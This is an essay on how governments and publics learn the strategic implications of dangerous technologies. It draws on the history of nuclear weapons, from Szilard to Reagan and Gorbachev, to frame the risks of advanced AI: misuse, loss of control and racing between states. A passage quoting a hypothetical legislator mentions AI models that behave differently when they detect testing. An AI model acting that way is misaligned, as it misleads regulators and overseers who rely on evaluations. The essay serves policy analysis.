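# How Policymakers and the Public Come to Understand the Strategic Risks of Advanced AI

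## What counts as strategic understanding of a dangerous technology?

Understanding a dangerous technology strategically means knowing what it implies for rivals' choices, the balance of power and the means of control, as well as knowing that it is dangerous. Political scientists developed many of the ideas about this by studying nuclear weapons, but the same questions now arise about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. Legislators, officials and voters will decide, or fail to decide, how far to regulate these systems and whether to bargain over them with rival states, so it matters how well they understand these decisions and whether they can come to understand them before a disaster.

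People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI mostly fear misuse, loss of control or a destabilising rivalry between states. Misuse means that a person or group uses AI to do harm that used to take a team of specialists, such as making a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible. People fear this most from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Rivalry can be dangerous even without misuse or a malfunction, because states that expect a decisive advantage from AI may race for it, neglect safety, or attack a rival that seems about to win. These dangers also worsen one another, since a government afraid of coming second will be less willing to wait when engineers say they cannot yet control what they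 have built.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

A politician who calls AI a grave danger may know a great deal about it or almost nothing. To tell which, we need to keep apart five things that ordinary talk about "taking the risk seriously" runs together:

1. Awareness: knowing that people speak of a risk, without being able to say how it would arise or what follows from it.
2. Factual knowledge: knowing what the technology does, where it fails, and who has it.
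3. Strategic understanding: knowing what those facts imply for rivals, for the balance of power and for control.
4. Agreement about likelihood: accepting some particular estimate of how probable the catastrophe is.
5. Action: passing laws, spending money, signing treaties, declining to build.

A technology can be widely discussed but poorly understood, even by insiders. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Joseph Nye (2011) quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who complained that cyber security was important and much talked about, yet people discussed it with little clarity or understanding. Hayden had sat in small meetings in Washington that could not decide on a course of action because nobody in the room clearly understood the long-term legal and policy implications. The people at those meetings presumably knew more facts about computer intrusions than almost anyone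 outside, but they could not say what followed from those facts.

Agreement about likelihood needs the most care, because advocates tend to treat it as the test of whether someone understands the rest. A well-informed person may be able to explain exactly how a loss of control would happen and still conclude that the catastrophic risk from advanced AI is small. They may think that developers will notice and correct the faults in weaker systems in time, that progress will slow before the systems become dangerous, or that rival states will be too afraid of each other to gamble. Experts differ widely on these points. If we defined understanding as agreement with a high estimate, we would settle by definition a question that only evidence can settle. A person may also be terrified of AI without understanding anything about it.

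People's estimates of a risk do not determine what they will do about it. A legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred may vote for strict rules, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. Another who puts it at one in three may vote against the same rules because they believe the rules would only let a more reckless competitor take the lead.

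### How governments learn

Moving from ignorance to understanding is usually called learning, a concept scholars have found difficult. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, called the field a "conceptual minefield", and Zaki, in *Policy Learning*, uses the same image for research on public policy, where decades of work have produced many overlapping "learning types" and little agreement on how they relate. Levy is clear that learning need not be improvement, since a government can learn something false and act on it with conviction. Leaders regularly draw lessons from history, and these lessons often influence policy more than the ordinary rules of evidence would justify.

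The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf distinguishes facts from implications, means from ends, and individuals from collectives. These distinctions clear up much of the confusion.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, distinguishes factual learning, which means acquiring facts about a weapon's physical effects, from inferential learning, which means drawing implications for policy and strategy. He uses the distinction to argue against Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who held that nuclear weapons are so obviously destructive that any leader who owns them becomes cautious. Knopf replies that leaders have to learn both what a nuclear weapon does and which actions make its use more likely. The facts do not determine the inference. The same facts have led some people to conclude that the world must abolish nuclear weapons, others that states should arrange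 their forces so that nobody gains by striking first, and others that superiority is worth having.

Such differences can appear inside a single army. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) cites in its notes a Soviet general who wrote in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics. It also cites a Soviet lieutenant colonel who warned that ruling out victory in advance led to "moral disarmament". The two officers probably agreed about the size of the explosions but drew different conclusions about strategy. AI leaves at least as much room for such disagreement. Suppose that a new model can find software flaws that human experts have missed. One official will conclude that the state should restrict the model, another that it should use the model to repair the country's own networks, and a third that it should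 break into a rival's networks before the rival has a similar model.

Knopf's distinction between means and ends goes back to Nye, who separated simple learning, in which a government changes its means but keeps its goals, from complex learning, in which it revises its goals. Levy notes that scholars of organisations had drawn a parallel distinction between "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning. Nye gives an example of simple learning in which the US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison after watching the Soviet Union do so with a new missile. The Air Force had found a better way to base a missile without having to reconsider the missile's purpose.

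A policy that looks wise as simple learning can look foolish as complex learning. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, give the example of Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield. These may well be the correct answer to a tactical problem, but they may be a mistake for stability between India and Pakistan, because they prolong and sharpen the fears that lead each side to arm against the other. Similarly, a government that guards its AI laboratories better in order to stay ahead has changed its means, while one that asks whether being ahead would make it safe has begun to examine its ends. It may then keep those ends or adopt worse ones, since complex learning does not guarantee wisdom either.

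Governments learn through individuals. Khan and Jacobs describe how what an individual learns can enter an institution, for example through standard operating procedures. They also report the view of Peter Lavoy, an American specialist on South Asia, that governments can learn but rarely do. In his account, complex learning requires leaders who challenge fundamental assumptions and organisations that reward people for doing so. Organisations often discourage such challenges instead. Levy cites one explanation for the American government's failure to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, which is that subordinates ran a personal risk if they told the truth. Different parts of a government also learn different lessons at different speeds, as Nye observes, and a general may follow a private policy unlike the official one. It is therefore rarely useful to say that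 "the government understands AI" without saying which officials understand it, whether they have any say in the decision, and what remains in the files and procedures when they leave.

### Why rivals must learn together

A government might learn everything it could about a dangerous technology and still be no safer. Knopf argued in *The importance of international learning* (2003) that learning by one state will often not be enough to change how states treat each other, so scholars should study learning shared by two or more states as a separate subject. Shared understanding is what matters here. Rival governments have it when they understand a danger in similar ways and each knows that the other does.

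A government with the same understanding of a dangerous technology can act in opposite ways depending on what it thinks its rival understands. Suppose it has concluded that a race to build superintelligence might end in a loss of control for everyone. If it believes its rival has reached the same conclusion, it has a reason to propose mutual limits. If it believes the rival sees only the benefits of winning, it may decide to hurry, reasoning that a cautious winner is better than a careless one.

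Rivals can draw incompatible lessons from the same events, as India and Pakistan did after their military standoff of 2001–2002. Khan and Jacobs report that India concluded a long mobilisation of its army could force favourable changes in Pakistani policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation, together with its nuclear weapons, had deterred India. Both governments came away more confident, but Khan and Jacobs judge both lessons exaggerated and ask whether the two countries prevented the war themselves or outside intervention did.

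Similar beliefs can also form on both sides without any contact. Nye found that the United States and the Soviet Union separately learned several of the same lessons about nuclear weapons, and that more than two decades passed before those lessons led to formal cooperation. Knopf adds that even when rivals share an understanding, accidents and miscalculations can still start a war.

### The Collingridge dilemma

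The longer society takes to understand a technology, the harder the technology becomes to change. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

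The Internet fits the pattern well. Nye describes its designers as a small community of people who knew one another. They built an open system with little attention to security, though they could have built it differently. The commercial Web then grew from a few million users in the early 1990s to some two billion by 2011. By then the network's weaknesses were obvious, but re-engineering it would take years and still leave some routes of attack open.

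Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could later reverse, and did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. His advice is sensible but fits some AI risks badly, since a loss of control is by definition hard or impossible to undo. The dilemma also doesn't always favour early regulation. Someone who thinks the danger is small can fairly reply that rules written in ignorance may suppress benefits or guard against the wrong thing, and that bad rules become entrenched too.

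Strategic understanding concerns incentives as well as effects, and people can reason about incentives early. The American strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues had published the main outline of nuclear deterrence by 1946. But the hydrogen bomb undermined much of their reasoning within a decade, so an early insight may need revising before governments have fully absorbed it.

### Three statements by a legislator

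Suppose a legislator makes three statements about AI on different occasions. The first is at a rally: "The experts are telling us that AI could wipe out humanity. We cannot sit on our hands." This shows awareness and a wish for action, but the legislator has not said how AI could wipe out humanity or what anyone should do about it.

At a committee meeting some months later, the legislator says, "The companies test their models before release. Some models find flaws in software that its own makers missed, and some behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested." This is useful factual knowledge. If a model behaves differently under test, the test results are in doubt, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them, such as a regulator or a foreign government. But the legislator has not drawn that inference, and we should not credit the legislator with it.

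The last statement comes in a debate on a treaty: "If we halt our largest training runs and Beijing cannot check that we have, it has every reason to speed up. We would do the same in its place. So before I vote, I want to know what an inspector would count, whether chips, electricity or something else. I put the chance of a catastrophe at under one in a hundred." (A training run is the long computation that produces a new model.) This shows strategic understanding because the legislator has considered the rival's side, seen that an agreement would depend on verification, and asked a question whose answer could change the vote. The low estimate does not count against the legislator, and neither would opposing the treaty, provided the reasoning took the rival's likely response into account. The reasoning might be wrong, since Beijing may be able to check more than the legislator supposes,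 but further facts could correct it. The statement at the rally is too vague for any fact about AI to correct.

### What can serve as evidence

The example makes understanding look easier to identify than it is, because a staff member may have written all of the third statement. Nobody can observe understanding directly, and each kind of evidence for it can mislead in a different way. Levy warned that measuring the structure of people's beliefs is difficult, slow and requires a lot of data.

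Private papers, such as diaries, memoranda and minutes, are most revealing when their authors did not expect the public to read them. Historians usually get them decades later, too late to help with a technology that changes every few months. Their authors also had readers in mind, even if only a superior, and were less candid where telling the truth carried a personal risk.

Questions in legislative hearings provide immediate evidence of what legislators understand. Follow-up questions are better evidence than opening ones, because a legislator has to understand an answer to press on it. Staff write much of the rest for the cameras. Silence is also weak evidence of ignorance, since a member who has had a classified briefing may know a good deal and ask nothing in public.

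Surveys reach people who leave no written records and attend no hearings, and pollsters can repeat them from year to year. But they are best at recording awareness and agreement. Respondents will give opinions on subjects they have never thought about, and a small change of wording can shift the result. An answer of "very concerned" about AI doesn't show what the respondent understands about rivals or control. Even a correct answer to a factual question doesn't show whether the respondent can infer the fact's strategic implications.

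Choices in simulated crises come closer to showing strategic understanding, since players must respond to an opponent and deal with the consequences during the game. But the designers decide what the opponent can do, so players may be learning the designers' assumptions. Players also face no real consequences for their mistakes. Nye noted in 2011 that the American government had run a number of war games, but nobody had experienced the unintended and cascading effects of a real cyber war.

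Laws and treaties are hard to make, but they are firmer evidence of action than of understanding. A legislature may pass a law to satisfy a lobby, copy a neighbour or quiet a scandal, and it may pass none because members who understand the problem cannot agree on a remedy. Knopf's work on the nuclear freeze movement, the American protest campaign of the early 1980s, shows how hard it can be to infer a belief from a decision. The Reagan administration had meant to complete a large programme of new weapons before negotiating with the Soviet Union, but pressure from the movement led it to begin talks earlier. The talks alone therefore did not prove that the administration saw nuclear weapons differently. Yet Knopf also finds some evidence that the protests drew out an anti-nuclear streak already latent in Reagan, so a change in thinking may have played some part.

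## How did governments come to understand nuclear weapons?

The United States and Britain have opened most of their wartime papers on the atomic bomb, so historians can trace who understood it, when, and what they did. Before August 1945, a few scientists and officials had worked out much of what the bomb would mean for war and for relations between states, but the people who foresaw the most rarely made the decisions. The leaders of the two superpowers did not jointly declare that nobody could win a nuclear war until forty years later, after several frightening crises.

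### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. This is a process in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one other, so the energy released multiplies almost instantly. Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war, and he quickly saw the idea's military use. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) identifies only one other physicist who had the idea before 1939, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, who did little with it.

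The idea of a chain reaction became easy to reach once the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. When the news got out in January, three more physicists saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard begged his colleagues not to publish. He persuaded Enrico Fermi in New York, with difficulty, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the crucial measurement in April. A week later German officials met in secret to discuss fission, and the German war office started a project.

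Katja Grace examined Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a technological danger and reducing it in a long case study, published by the AI research institute MIRI and summarised in its *New report* (2015). She found that his predictions were good and his results mixed. His patent didn't keep the idea secret in any way that mattered or bring it to the military's attention. His secrecy campaign kept many sensitive results out of the journals and probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

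Szilard's influence is hard to measure, as the case of graphite shows. He stopped Fermi from publishing evidence that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is unclear how much the secrecy helped because, as Ord notes, Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

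Szilard also tried to warn the American government that Germany might build a bomb, by persuading Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* dates the letter to 2 August 1939 and credits it with leading eventually to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace is more doubtful, because although Roosevelt did set up a committee on uranium, she does not think it caused the later acceleration. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of money, and puts American spending at about $15 million in the first three years of the programme, compared with $1.8 billion in the last three. Although Roosevelt knew about the possibility of a bomb from 1939, his government behaved for most of the next three years as if it were a minor scientific question.

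### A strategic argument in a physics memorandum

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, helped prompt the British government to act. They calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, whereas an earlier French estimate had been in tons. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told British officials that they did not feel competent to discuss the weapon's strategic value, but they went on to discuss it well.

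The Frisch-Peierls memorandum made the case for nuclear deterrence in 1940, five years before anyone had an atomic bomb. It argued that no building could resist the explosion and no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. Britain should therefore build the bomb even if it never meant to attack with it. The memorandum also warned that radioactive dust would drift on the wind and kill large numbers of civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use at all.

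They had no evidence that any German scientist had had the same idea, but all the relevant data had been published. They suggested watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and the movements of a Munich professor who had invented the best separation method. Britain might never find out whether Germany was working on a bomb, and starting after Germany had succeeded would be too late, so they recommended starting work at once and in secret.

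The memorandum's physics was partly wrong. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although it would have worked with less, and separating the uranium took years, not the months Frisch and Peierls had hoped for. The strategic reasoning still held because it depended only on the bomb being possible and shelters being useless. However, the memorandum did not discuss how two countries with such weapons would coexist.

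The British government's MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. The British sent the report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered and described the results to the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who took up the cause. Meanwhile, John Cairncross, a Soviet spy working as a minister's private secretary, had sent Moscow a summary. Ord points out that the Soviet Union learned of the British findings at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier.

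### Bohr's failure

When the American programme expanded, Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from them, while the politicians spent very little time on the subject.

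The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to get around the rule. In 1944 he argued that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and include the Soviets in a system to control it, because secrecy would produce an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand.

Roosevelt's agreement cannot have been very strong. In a note they initialled in September 1944, he and Churchill refused to tell the world about the bomb and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. The note was also oddly tentative about using the bomb on Japan. Jensen (2021), in an essay on Hiroshima and the Cold War, points to its wording that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration", be used and that the Japanese "should be warned".

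Churchill was protecting a secret he had already lost, since Soviet spies were inside both programmes. Ord infers from this that Bohr's plan had little downside, though he doubts anyone can say how much it would have done to prevent the Cold War. Stalin knew that his allies were hiding the bomb from him, and might have seen an offer from them as another manoeuvre. But the episode does establish that Bohr, unlike Churchill, understood the need to plan for the Soviet Union eventually having the bomb.

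### The briefing of 25 April 1945

Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president on 12 April 1945, after less than three months as vice-president. Hamby notes in *Truman and the Bomb* that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the head of the bomb project, General Leslie Groves, briefed him less than two weeks later. The meeting, which Wellerstein calls Truman's first full briefing in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, lasted about forty-five minutes.

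Groves brought *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which presented the bomb as a weapon that should win the war sooner and save American lives. It added that the country would be much safer in future if it kept its lead. Stimson brought *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), which assumed that the lead would not last, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process and cheaper methods would probably follow. Stimson warned that a small nation or even a group might one day build a bomb in secret and use it without warning against a much stronger country. He wrote that "civilization might be completely destroyed" if the weapon was not controlled, and that control would require rights of inspection that no government had ever contemplated.

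Stimson's paper shows excellent strategic understanding. In it he discusses rivals, the balance of power and the means of control, and admits that nobody yet knew how to achieve that control. Yet the paper had almost no effect on whether the United States would use the bomb. Truman never signed an order to use it. *Four Days in May* (2025), a study of Stimson's part in the decision, traces the military directive of 25 July, which Stimson personally approved, to discussions that had begun months or even years earlier. According to the National Security Archive (2017), Truman only concurred with what Stimson, Groves and others already expected to do, and later claimed more responsibility than the documents support. He did back Stimson in sparing Kyoto. Stimson recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he had never heard a responsible member of the government suggest that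 the bomb should not be used.

That recollection leaves out the scientists. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German émigré James Franck and including Szilard, sent Washington the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly by secrecy or by buying up uranium, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement on control. It proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. It predicted that if Washington went ahead without an agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after, and other countries would take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

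Officials considered a demonstration of the bomb, but the government's four scientific advisers, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, reluctantly concluded that they could not find one that would persuade Japan to surrender. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender with full knowledge of the terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached him. Both groups understood the weapon but disagreed about whether ending the war should take priority over preventing an arms race.

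At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stimson doubted that America could safely share the bomb with the Soviet Union while it remained a police state. On 11 September, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that he had reconsidered, and that the bomb could not be used to change the Soviet system. He now wanted to approach Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. This comes close to complex learning, since he had stopped treating the bomb as a means of pressure. He retired ten days later, and his conclusion had little influence in government after that.

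*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that influential people seriously considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly to an international body between 1944 and 1951. This idea led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. Zaidi and Dafoe partly blame secrecy, which had kept most officials from thinking about the subject until they had to negotiate over it.

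### The strategists

Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, is said to have realised on reading about Hiroshima that everything he had written was obsolete. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited, he argued that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. A country could not defend its cities against atomic bombs, because even a few that got through would be ruinous. For the same reason, having more bombs than the enemy would bring little safety once the enemy had enough. A country's first requirement was the ability to retaliate after an attack.

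William Borden, a young bomber pilot who later ran the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. In a book published the same year, he argued that a future war would be a duel between nuclear forces, and that the side that destroyed the other's weapons could win. American strategists have debated these two positions ever since.

Brodie later joined RAND, a research organisation that the Air Force paid to think about such problems. Ord regards RAND as a better arrangement than the wartime ban on policy advice, because the government could commission ideas from outsiders without having to follow them. In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fight from bases close to the Soviet Union. RAND's best-known discovery came when Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues calculated that a modest Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of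 the bombers on the ground. The bases had made the force look formidable, but they also gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike early in a crisis.

Wohlstetter published the general argument in 1959 as "The Delicate Balance of Terror": owning bombs did not automatically deter an attack. To retaliate, a force had to survive the first blow, receive an order, reach the enemy, get through the defences and still do enough damage. Failure at any step could make the threat empty. Brodie had named survival as a requirement in 1946, but the study of the bases had shown that the Air Force, even with some of the best-informed officers in the world in charge, was not meeting it.

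### Leaders and their crises

Presidents learned more slowly than the analysts, and mostly while in office. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, because he thought America had to have it "if only for bargaining power with the Soviets". Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 and spoke of using nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet. By 1956, according to Jensen, he was rejecting staff proposals for limited nuclear war because he believed any such war would escalate.

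Governments came to understand nuclear weapons partly through physical evidence. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that they expected to yield five megatons. It yielded about three times as much because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of them died. That same month the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues made him retract the statement because official doctrine held that only capitalism would perish. Two years later Nikita Khrushchev, who had helped push Malenkov aside, announced that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable.

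Both leaders had become more cautious, but this did not prevent the next two crises. During the confrontation over Berlin in 1961, the economist Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. He thought it had a fair chance of working and would cause perhaps half a million to a million Soviet casualties. If it went wrong, Soviet retaliation might kill five to ten million Americans. The estimates appalled some officials, but Kennedy approved contingency plans whose final stage was the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

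In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy resisted advice to bomb them and imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders were trying to avoid war, but neither fully controlled the forces that could start one. Four Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and their commanders had no clear orders about when to fire them. The Americans did not know about those torpedoes, or about the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned about the short-range weapons only in 1992.

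McNamara had hoped that the superpowers could fight a limited war by agreed rules, but the Cuban missile crisis persuaded him that nobody could control one. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both read plenty of warnings before 1962, but they learned from the crisis what it was like to be in charge while events moved faster than their orders.

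By 1983 most of the leaders who had been through the Cuban missile crisis were no longer in office. That September a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, but Simon Miles, a historian who has worked in Eastern bloc archives, finds little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

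Whatever Moscow really thought, Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended one. He had believed American intentions were obvious, and the events of that autumn persuaded him that they were not. At Geneva in November 1985, he and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Brodie had said much the same in 1946, but now the two leaders had said it to each other in public, which made it a shared understanding as well as a private conviction. They still had to settle what to do about it. They fell out the following year over Reagan's plans for missile defence, and did not agree to scrap a whole class of missiles until December 1987.

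### What the superpowers had learned by 1987

In the year of that agreement, Nye examined what the superpowers had learned in five areas: destructive power, control problems, proliferation, arms race stability and the structure of deterrent forces. He found that they had learned more in some areas than in others, and the record supports this finding.

Leaders on both sides eventually understood how destructive the weapons were, as the Geneva statement shows. But this understanding may not have been the main reason for early American restraint. Nye cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suggested that officials' moral and public-relations concerns may have mattered more than fear of escalation. This is consistent with the Korean War, when the United States refrained from using the bomb even though the Soviet Union could barely have retaliated against American territory.

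The two sides reached useful but rather modest agreements on problems of control. Each feared accidents, unauthorised launches and misread signals, and neither would gain if the other had one. They first set up the communications link, then agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents. The Americans also fitted many of their weapons with electronic locks, known as permissive action links, and told the Soviet Union about the idea. This was largely simple learning, because a government could make its weapons safer without reconsidering their purpose.

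The Soviet Union sharply changed its policy on proliferation. It helped China towards a bomb in the 1950s, stopped when the alliance deteriorated, and then worked with the United States on the 1968 treaty meant to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By 1985 Gorbachev was praising the international non-proliferation system as an instrument of peace, in a speech that Nye quotes. The two governments shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

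Governments found the stability of the arms race harder to understand. In 1967 McNamara explained to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that missile defences would provoke the other side to build more missiles. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. But in the same period the United States began putting several warheads on each missile. Senators had urged a halt to tests of these missiles in 1970, warning that the Soviet Union would copy the innovation and that each side's missiles would then threaten more of the other's. The Soviet Union did copy it, and in 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had helped to make the policy, said he wished he had thought through its implications more carefully.

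The superpowers agreed least about what forces deterrence required. The Soviet general and the lieutenant colonel of 1965 had disagreed over whether anyone could win a nuclear war, and people in both countries still disagreed about this two decades later. Some analysts wanted only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, while others wanted to be able to destroy the enemy's forces. Nye also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who doubted that Soviet leaders had learned much from the Americans about any of this.

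The superpowers learned most where the same measure benefited both, and least where a new idea threatened a large programme or a military service's reason for existing. Even so, mutual deterrence and arms control had become "deeply embedded" in their relationship by the end of the Cold War, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*.

### What the public made of it

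Americans first heard of the atomic bomb as the weapon that had ended the war or was about to end it. The White House announcement described Hiroshima as an important army base and dwelt on Pearl Harbor. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85 per cent approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10 per cent disapproved. A survey by the magazine *Fortune* later that year offered more choices. Just over half of respondents thought the United States had used the two bombs correctly, nearly a quarter wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender, and about one in seven would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb on an unpopulated area first. Fewer than one in twenty thought the United States should not have used it at all.

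These answers reveal a good deal about feeling towards Japan in 1945 but very little about what people understood of the bomb. In national surveys in 1946, the sociologist Leonard Cottrell and the survey researcher Sylvia Eberhart found that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb. That figure does not show whether those Americans thought a monopoly on it would last or inspection could work.

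Journalism informed the public about the bomb's human consequences. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors and described radiation sickness in detail. The National Security Archive records that it unsettled some readers about the bombings, and that Stimson, troubled by this and other criticism, published his defence of the decision in *Harper's*. The government was now explaining itself to citizens who knew something about the bomb's effects on people, but not its effects on relations between states.

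Films reached still more people. On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors sicken in the town of Lawrence. Opponents of Reagan's policies hoped the film would turn opinion against him, and his staff feared that it might. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views of defence policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared opinion before and after, and found that the film had more effect on how much people thought about nuclear war than on what they wanted the government to do.

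Researchers had reason to be careful with such results. Viewers chose to watch, so they may have differed from those who did not. The network had also publicised the film for weeks, so many people had probably heard the argument before the first interviews. A study of one evening also cannot detect a slow effect. Still, the results fit the distinction between salience and understanding. The film showed viewers what nuclear war would be like, but they could conclude from it either that the country needed fewer missiles or that it needed a stronger deterrent.

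Reagan watched the television film *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The film should not be credited with his 1985 joint statement with Gorbachev in Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won, since he had said the same as early as 1982.

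### Did leaders ever accept the nuclear revolution?

The history so far suggests that governments gradually came to accept Brodie's view. Many political scientists agree, and call the result the nuclear revolution. In their theory, once a state can retaliate after any attack, nobody can conquer it, extra weapons add nothing, and pursuing defence or superiority wastes money. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin (2019) accepts the central insight, that almost no political aim could justify a thermonuclear war, but denies that the United States ever behaved as the rest of the theory predicts.

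The United States has spent more on nuclear weapons than any other country, although hardly any country has been in less danger of conquest. It planned to use them first in some wars and authorised some commanders in advance to fire them. It worked hard to stop other states, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb, even though deterrence theory implies that the bomb would have made them more cautious. After accepting roughly equal numbers of weapons in the arms control agreements of the 1970s, it spent heavily on accuracy, missile defence, and ways of finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, which a country would want if it hoped to destroy an enemy's forces before they could be used. Soviet leaders noticed, and doubted that they could keep a secure force for retaliation. A 2003 RAND study found that the planned American force was still larger than deterrence alone required and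 looked best suited to a pre-emptive strike on Russian and Chinese forces.

Gavin concludes that the United States has consistently tried to escape the limits that nuclear weapons place on its freedom of action. Defenders of the theory of the nuclear revolution can answer that it describes the situation leaders are in, which some leaders misjudge. Robert Jervis, its leading exponent, argued in the 1980s that American strategy was illogical because it sought advantages that mutual vulnerability had made worthless. But a theory that explains every contrary policy as an error is hard to test, and if the Soviet Union did fear for its ability to retaliate, the competition was not worthless to either side.

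The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case for both camps. The United States had many times more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union in 1962. Those who believe in nuclear superiority can point out that Khrushchev removed his missiles, while those who believe in the nuclear revolution can point out that Kennedy, despite this advantage, secretly traded away American missiles in Turkey because he would not risk losing even a few cities.

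Richard Nixon understood the argument for mutual assured destruction but disliked its conclusion. Gavin quotes the historian James Cameron, who writes that Nixon hated mutual assured destruction and thought its logic defeatist, yet signed the agreements that enshrined it. Historians therefore cannot assume that every leader who departed from the theory misunderstood it, or that signing a treaty meant agreeing with its logic.

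### Foresight that officials could not recognise

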